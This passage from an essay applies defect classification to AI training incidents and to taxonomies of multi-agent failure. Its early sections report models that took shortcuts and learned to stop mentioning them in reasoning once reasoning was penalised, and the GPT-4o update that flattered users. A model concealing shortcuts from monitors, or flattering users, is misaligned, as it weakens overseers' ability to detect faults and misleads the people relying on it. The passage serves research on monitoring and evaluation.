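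Correcting the penalty leaves a second problem. The model was already taking shortcuts when the run began, and the comparison run shows only that it kept writing about them. To stop the shortcuts, engineers could improve the tests, change the tasks, add a better penalty on the final answers or train on different examples. Because this behaviour has several possible remedies, Google's case contains the same kind of problem as OpenAI's, in addition to the definite one. A model that has already learned not to write about its shortcuts would also need retraining.

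### The same mistake elsewhere

Other developers have made this mistake, so its class could have more than one member. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Near the end of Opus 4.6's training, a separate technical error had exposed its reasoning in under 0.01% of samples. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, which seems to have happened because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid training on it.

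Grouping the three incidents by symptom would put them in one class, but ODC would separate them by the fix each needed. The two technical errors needed code repairs, so a team would inspect how it builds training tasks. More code inspection would not have prevented the Opus 4 incident, which needed a decision about what the training system should do. If the system had a written design, ODC would classify that incident as a function defect.

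Redwood Research suggests auditing 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8% of samples contain exposed reasoning, the chance that the audit includes none of them is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. For the smaller error, the audit would have at most a 1% chance of including an affected sample, and the team would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance. These figures apply only if the auditor knows that exposed reasoning is a defect, which would not have been clear for Opus 4.

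Another test proposed by Redwood Research checks for exposure directly. Engineers change the reasoning in a recorded episode, leave everything else the same and recompute the reward. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the reasoning is influencing it. In ODC terms, this is a function test with the variation trigger, and engineers can run it before they train a production model on the faulty reward.

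OpenAI also found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected how well people could monitor them. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. In Google's small run, by contrast, the effect was large. The same correction can thus accompany very different amounts of harm, which is why Chillarege and colleagues record causes and effects in separate groups of attributes. They also recommend a third group for whatever distinguishes one set of defects from another, such as the project or the tools. For training, this group could include the model version, the training run and the kind of task.

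### The case against transferring ODC

The table summarises the coding of the two main cases.

| Question | GPT-4o update | Google's training run |
|---|---|---|
| What did engineers correct? | The system prompt, then the whole set of weights; no identified fault | What the penalty applied to |
| What exposed the problem? | Ordinary use, perhaps requests for personal advice | A comparison of solutions with reasoning |
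| Which activity found it? | Monitoring after release | Analysis of an existing run |
| What did it affect? | Users' wellbeing and decisions | Developers' ability to detect shortcuts |
| Which stage does it point to? | Probably combining the changes | Implementing the reward |

A sceptic can argue that ODC works in the second column only because the fault was in ordinary software. The flattery was a learned behaviour, to which neither ODC's defect types nor its unit of measurement applies. Chillarege counts necessary changes, but when any one of four changes would stop the chatbot's flattery, some change is necessary and no particular one is, so the team has nothing definite to count.

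The same difficulty affects duplicate reports. If 1,000 guests report failed bookings and one repair stops all the failures, the team can merge the reports into a single defect. If 1,000 users report flattering answers, some about health and others about business plans, it may be unclear whether the answers share a fault. Retraining might stop both kinds of flattery even if they had separate causes. The number of defects would then depend on how the team grouped the complaints.

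Flattery is also a matter of degree. OpenAI described the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic and the earlier version it restored as more balanced, so the earlier version may also have flattered users, but less. A team could set a limit on how often the model may flatter users, but lowering that limit would create new defects even if the model stayed the same.

Recording whatever remedy the engineers used would produce tidy but misleading data. OpenAI first changed the system prompt because that was quick. A company that always did so would accumulate "prompt" defects, while one that preferred rollbacks would accumulate "version" defects, even if both trained their models equally badly. Their distributions would differ because they respond to emergencies differently, much as with the spacecraft anomalies.

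The alternative is to ask engineers which part of the training was at fault, but when several changes interact, their answers are guesses, which ODC's inventors wanted to avoid. If a company cannot establish what went wrong, assigning a precise class adds no information, and raters might agree closely only because they read the same post-mortem.

### What teams can still record

The best reply begins with the attributes that do not depend on a correction. *Software Quality Engineering* (Tian, 2005) includes trigger, impact and severity in a "failure view" of defects. A tester who doesn't know which weights produced flattery can still record that it appeared when a user asked for personal advice, and can just as easily record the activity that found it.

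These answers can help a company decide what to test. Suppose it records 40 unwanted behaviours in a year. Automated evaluations find 10, expert testers find 6, trials with users find 4, and the other 20 are found only after release. If 12 of those 20 occur in responses to requests for personal advice, and none of the behaviours found before release do, the company should test more of those requests. It can reach this conclusion without retraining a model. It would still need clear rules for deciding when two reports describe the same behaviour, and evidence that different people choose the same trigger when they classify it.

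OpenAI's response supports this reply. The company decided to test models for flattery before release, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to sometimes let willing users try a model early. All three decisions followed from knowing which checks had missed the problem, and OpenAI could make them without finding a fault in the weights or determining how much the thumbs-up signal had contributed.

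Changes to the training setup can also be classified. People write or choose the reward signals, their relative weights, the examples and the scoring code, and a team can keep a history of them. The team could record an emergency measure, such as a new prompt or a rollback, separately from any later change to the setup. It would assign a defect type only to the later change, and only if repeated training runs showed that the change removed the behaviour. Otherwise it would leave the type blank. Many blanks would be awkward for the analysts, but classifying each rollback would wrongly imply that someone had found the fault.

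Leaving out one change at a time and retraining could help fill in the blanks. Three changes have eight possible combinations, including all and none, but 10 have 1,024, so a team could test only some of them, perhaps on a smaller model. In the hotel's case, the tests would show that removing either new signal is enough to fix the problem. The team would then know that the two signals caused it together, which is a better description than blaming whichever one the engineers happened to remove.

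This reply works for testing, because triggers can be used to assess checks on a trained model as they are for software tests. It works less well for development, where ODC relies on defect types. These types can also describe mistakes in the training setup that have a definite correction, such as the misapplied penalty. But when many different changes would stop a behaviour, the sceptic is right that the choice of correction is a poor measure of what went wrong.

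### Looking for a definite correction

Knowing more about how training produces behaviour might narrow the choice. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The researchers verified it on different training pipelines and want to use such measurements to design interventions that address root causes.

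For the hotel's chatbot, this kind of measurement might show that both new signals favoured flattery and that nothing else in the update did. Engineers would still have to choose between removing a signal, reducing the weights and rewriting the main signal, so the method would not necessarily identify a single defect type. But the type might matter less. If researchers could reliably measure how much each part of training contributed to a behaviour, a team could record those contributions directly instead of inferring the stage from the correction. The team would first have to check the measurements against training runs with known faults, such as a deliberately distorted reward.

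Tracing a behaviour to particular training examples could help in a similar way. If removing a set of examples and retraining stopped the flattery, the team would have a candidate correction. The correction would be definite only if those examples were wrong by some independent standard, for instance if they included high ratings for advice that experts considered dangerous. Otherwise, removing them might only have offset a fault in the reward.

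Researchers also try to find the internal parts of a model that produce a behaviour. Suppose suppressing one such part stopped the hotel's chatbot from flattering guests. Suppression would be another sufficient remedy, but the part might also help the chatbot comfort a guest who had lost a passport. To treat the change as the correction of a fault, engineers would need to show that the part was doing something wrong and that a second team investigating the same flattery would find the same part.

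## Classifying the failures of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine and using the results to decide what to do next. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide the work and exchange messages. Developers can save each run's messages, tool calls and results in an execution trace. When a run fails, the trace is usually the first evidence available, and nobody has corrected anything yet, so researchers classify most agent failures by what they can see in the trace.

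Suppose the hotel uses three agents, and a guest asks for a step-free room for under €150. The planning agent passes on only the price limit, the booking agent reserves a room up a flight of stairs, and the checking agent approves it. Someone reading the trace could say that the planner withheld information, that the system ignored the guest's requirements or that the checker made a mistake. All three descriptions are accurate, but none identifies what to change. The planner's instructions might not mention special requirements, the form it fills in might have no field for them, or the model might tend to drop details from requests. Engineers could correct the instructions or the form directly, but the model's tendency, like the chatbot's flattery, has several possible remedies.

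A label can also describe an error that did no harm. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined debates in which several models discuss a question before answering. Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91% contained at least one error from their taxonomy. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of successful debates and 35% of failed ones, but agents persisted with a wrong view of the question in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. An analyst who read only the failed debates could easily have blamed reasoning errors for the failures.

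### Fourteen failure modes

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which divides failures into 14 modes in three groups. Several later schemes start from MAST.

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
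| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
| Task verification | Stopping too early; missing or incomplete checks; incorrect checks |

The researchers derived the modes by reading about 150 traces without a fixed list. An earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 modes in four groups. In three rounds of five traces each, annotators labelled traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. On fresh traces from systems that had not been used to develop the categories, kappa was 0.79.

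Both scores are high, but the rounds were small. Each annotator made 70 yes-or-no decisions on five traces, and decisions about the same trace are not independent. The annotators had also discussed the definitions at length before they labelled the fresh traces, so they may have shared an understanding that is not in the written definitions.

The full collection, named *MAD* on its dataset card, has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks (software packages for building multi-agent systems). The traces were too many and too long to label by hand, so Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model as an annotator. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.77, nearly as high as the agreement between humans on fresh traces, but its counts of rare modes could still be inaccurate. If a mode occurs in 1% of traces and the model wrongly reports it in 1% of the others, about half the reported cases will be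 false.

Cemri and colleagues also used the categories to improve two systems. ChatDev, in which agents play roles in a software company, originally completed 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). Clearer role descriptions raised this to 11 (34.4%), and a change in how the agents worked together raised it to 13 (40.6%). If the results are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the larger improvement runs from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of about 38. The gains in the other system, AG2, were smaller, but the researchers repeated those tests six times. Neither experiment shows how much the taxonomy contributed, because developers who had read some failed traces without using the taxonomy might have made the same changes.

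### Agreement on cases that nobody has discussed

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of agreement in *Repair or Resample?*. They ran 200 web tasks on each of three frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. They combined six MAST modes into four broader categories, extending one of them to cover problems such as failed tool calls. Three annotators practised on other examples before independently labelling all 536 failures. They could give a run more than one category, and also chose the earliest step at which someone could have acted on the error.

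| What the annotators judged | Fleiss' kappa | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Type of step where the run went wrong | 0.811 | 91% |
| Exact set of categories | 0.574 | 52% |
| Violation of a task constraint | 0.696 | 91% |
| Repeated or stalled progress | 0.374 | 69% |
| Unresolved problem during the run | 0.718 | 79% |
| Mismatch between plan, action and outcome | 0.688 | 83% |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for several raters. The type of step was the easiest to judge, with only four options: an agent's decision, a tool call, a tool's result or the final answer. All three annotators chose the same step in 74% of runs, although many runs had far more than four steps. They therefore agreed fairly well on where a run broke down, but less well on how to describe what had gone wrong.

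Repeated or stalled progress was the hardest category because annotators had to decide when another attempt stopped being reasonable. If the hotel's booking system times out and an agent tries again twice, one annotator might consider the retries sensible while another labels the run stalled. Luan and colleagues count repetition in this category only after the trace has established that the current plan cannot succeed, but annotators can still disagree about when that happened.

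A fourth annotator reviewed every case and produced the final labels. The published agreement figures imply that the three original annotators reported repeated or stalled progress in an average of about 21% of runs, compared with 54% in the final labels. As with the Mozilla reports, a change of annotator could therefore be mistaken for a change in the system.

The 0.574 for exact sets is not directly comparable with MAST's 0.79, because two sets match only if the annotators agree on all four categories. The average kappa for the four separate categories, 0.62, is a fairer comparison. It is still lower than MAST's figure, but Luan and colleagues used different categories, tasks and annotators, so the gap could have several causes.

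Other studies also report agreement among people who helped to shape the definitions. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) obtained a kappa of 0.89 on 30 failed runs, all from the three settings that had produced their nine categories. They then fixed the definitions and applied them to 45 runs from other collections. This was a good test of whether the categories cover new cases, but the 0.89 does not measure agreement on those runs. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labelled 50 runs by research agents and revised the taxonomy until they reached consensus. Their consensus shows that they could settle their differences, but someone who missed the discussions might still choose other labels. Agreement was also lower for failures that left no concrete evidence such as a code file contradicting the report.

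### Repairing a run or running it again

When an agent fails, the simplest remedy is to run it again. A language model's output is partly random, so the second run may differ. If the hotel's agents complete a request half the time, at least one of three reruns will succeed in 87.5% of cases (1 − 0.5³). An engineer who also changed a prompt before the reruns might credit the new prompt with those successes.

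Luan and colleagues tested this by comparing full reruns with replays that hold the earlier part of a run fixed. Their software records every model response and tool result. To replay a run, it restarts the system and supplies the recorded responses up to a chosen step. It then adds an instruction and lets the system continue normally. Any difference in the outcome must therefore arise from that step onwards.

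| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun | 3 | 37 (6.9%) |
| Rerun after the system reflects on its answer | 3 | 23 (4.3%) |
| Rerun with advice from a critic agent | 3 | 20 (3.7%) |
| Intervention at a random step | 1 | 20 (3.7%) |
| Intervention at the last step | 1 | 7 (1.3%) |
| Intervention at a suspicious step, guided by its symptoms | 1 | 108 (20.1%) |

Asking the system to reflect or giving it a critic's advice did no better than starting again. A team that tested only the critic might have credited 20 repairs to the advice. Luan and colleagues also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 new runs failed.

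A system may give the accepted answer even though the cause of the earlier failure remains. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the web pages the agents retrieved did not contain the data needed. After a full rerun, the system gave the accepted answer, 30%, with a note that it had relied on general weather patterns. Someone who classified the failure by its remedy would record a temporary fault that a rerun had fixed, although the agents still could not get the data.

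"Rerun" is therefore a poor class of correction. It groups failures by whether another attempt happened to succeed, which depends on how hard the task is and how many attempts are made. Like OpenAI's rollback, a rerun can end a failure without showing what was wrong.

The symptom-guided method provides better evidence, since it repaired about five times as many failures as an intervention at a random step. However, the two interventions differed in both the step and the instruction, so the experiment does not show how much the category itself helped. To find out, the researchers could intervene at the same suspicious step with an instruction meant for a different category. If that repaired as many failures, the category would have added little.

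A successful intervention also repairs only one run. An instruction to check for step-free access might save one guest's booking, but the next guest's request would go through the same agents with the same prompts. In ODC, the correction would be a lasting change to the system, tested on many new requests alongside an unchanged version.

### Newer models and other tasks

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests more broadly whether such categories are stable. It examines 6,028 failed runs by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks from 45 benchmarks. Each model ran in two harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and act as an agent. The study uses its own list of 12 failure modes, so it is more a test of this kind of classification than of MAST itself.

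Human annotators labelled a sample of the runs and reached a kappa of 0.66 across all the modes. The main text describes two annotators and 200 runs, while an appendix describes two panels of three and 182 runs. A language model then labelled the full set, but its agreement with the reference labels was only 0.51. Six of the 12 modes had a kappa below 0.5, and Shi and colleagues combined them into "Others" in the results. This was a sensible way to avoid overstating the evidence, but half the list did not support separate counts.

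The most common failure modes were the same for all three models in both harnesses: wrong factual answers, algorithmic bugs and changes that broke hidden tests. These categories can therefore describe failures in quite different systems. But "wrong factual answer" is so broad that it would probably be common in any set of knowledge questions. It does not distinguish an agent that never looked up the answer from one that found it but then relied on a less reliable page, as Gemini sometimes did.

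Some apparent agent failures were faults in the benchmarks. Shi and colleagues reviewed the hardest candidate tasks for a new benchmark and rejected about a third as broken. One programming task required log messages in a format that its instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution would fail. An annotator who trusted the test might classify this defect in the test as a coding failure by the agent.

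*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's categories to an agent running on three newer models. Incorrect verification was the failure mode that best separated failed runs from successful ones.

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

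The pattern holds for all three models, but the label is a stronger sign of failure for Gemini-3-Flash than for the other two. If half of each model's runs failed, 83% of the Gemini-3-Flash runs with this label would be failures, compared with about 65% for the others. A team that changed models would have to re-estimate how strongly the label indicates failure, much as ODC users have to calibrate their stage associations.

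*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that represent different people and keep their own information private. Three MAST modes, including loss of the conversation history, do not arise there because they can occur only when agents share a single process. Other modes change meaning in this setting. Withholding information is a failure in MAST, but an agent negotiating for a hotel guest should probably hide the guest's maximum price, and sharing it can be the failure. Raters could apply the MAST definition consistently and still count good behaviour as a fault.

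MAST's categories also miss some failures in its own collection of traces. When Barke and colleagues used an automated judge to apply their own categories to 1,022 MAST traces, 7.6% received labels with no MAST counterpart, such as a system failure or a request that no available tool could fulfil. This share is approximate because the judge agreed with human annotators on the category in 46% to 66% of cases, depending on the setting. In one case, an agent wrongly treated a file as downloaded, but the judge attributed the failure to a safety block much later in the run. *MAESTRO* (2026) also found that language models can disagree about the cause of a failure even when given the same evidence and definitions.

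### How the agent schemes compare with ODC

The categories in most of these schemes are not mutually exclusive. MAST gives each trace 14 separate yes-or-no labels, and in Luan and colleagues' final labels, each run falls into an average of 2.8 of the four categories. This suits a trace in which several things go wrong, but it makes the counts harder to interpret. One missing field in the hotel's form could lead to withheld information, a violated requirement and an incorrect check, so a single defect would add to three counts.

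Barke and colleagues make their categories exclusive by labelling only the critical failure, which they define as the first one the agents do not recover from. In the hotel's case, this would probably be the checking agent's approval if that agent normally catches missing requirements, or the planner's omission if it does not. Annotators therefore have to judge which failures the agents could still have recovered from. Luan and colleagues' annotators also chose one primary category for each run, and all three agreed on it in 86% of cases, compared with 52% for the exact set of categories. Some of that difference is expected, because people have fewer ways to disagree when they choose only one category.

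The agent schemes link failures to development less closely than ODC does. MAST relates its failure modes to stages before, during and after a run, whereas an ODC stage association points to a development activity such as design or coding. An incorrect check happens late in a run, but its source could be a vague prompt written at the start of the project. To build a stage association, a team would have to trace many failures to lasting corrections and record whether each correction changed the prompts, the tools, the way agents coordinate or the model.

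Agent researchers can more easily test whether the counts respond to a known change, because they can run the same tasks with two versions of a system. Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents retrieve evidence reduced failures on two sets of questions from 75% to 36%, and also reduced premature agreement. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but it made reasoning errors less common and led the group to suppress a correct minority answer more often.

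The categories have also guided some repairs. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents in which each agent held half the information needed for a task. They identified four common problems: inventing facts, not asking the partner for information, not combining the two halves, and accepting an answer without recalculating it. Instructions aimed at all four recovered a substantial part of the performance lost through working in pairs. Removing one instruction at a time showed that the most important problem depended on the type of task. This is stronger evidence that categories can guide a repair than the ChatDev result, although it comes from small tasks designed for the experiment. The IBM teams used their counts to change real projects, but had no comparison group.

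Agent researchers also report agreement more fully than Chillarege and colleagues, who published no agreement score in 1992. Cemri and colleagues tested agreement on new traces from unfamiliar systems. Luan and colleagues went further by reporting a score and confidence interval for each category and releasing the original annotations along with the final ones. Their agreement was weakest for stalled runs, so a team that adopts the scheme will know not to base a decision on the count of those runs until its own annotators agree on what "stalled" means.
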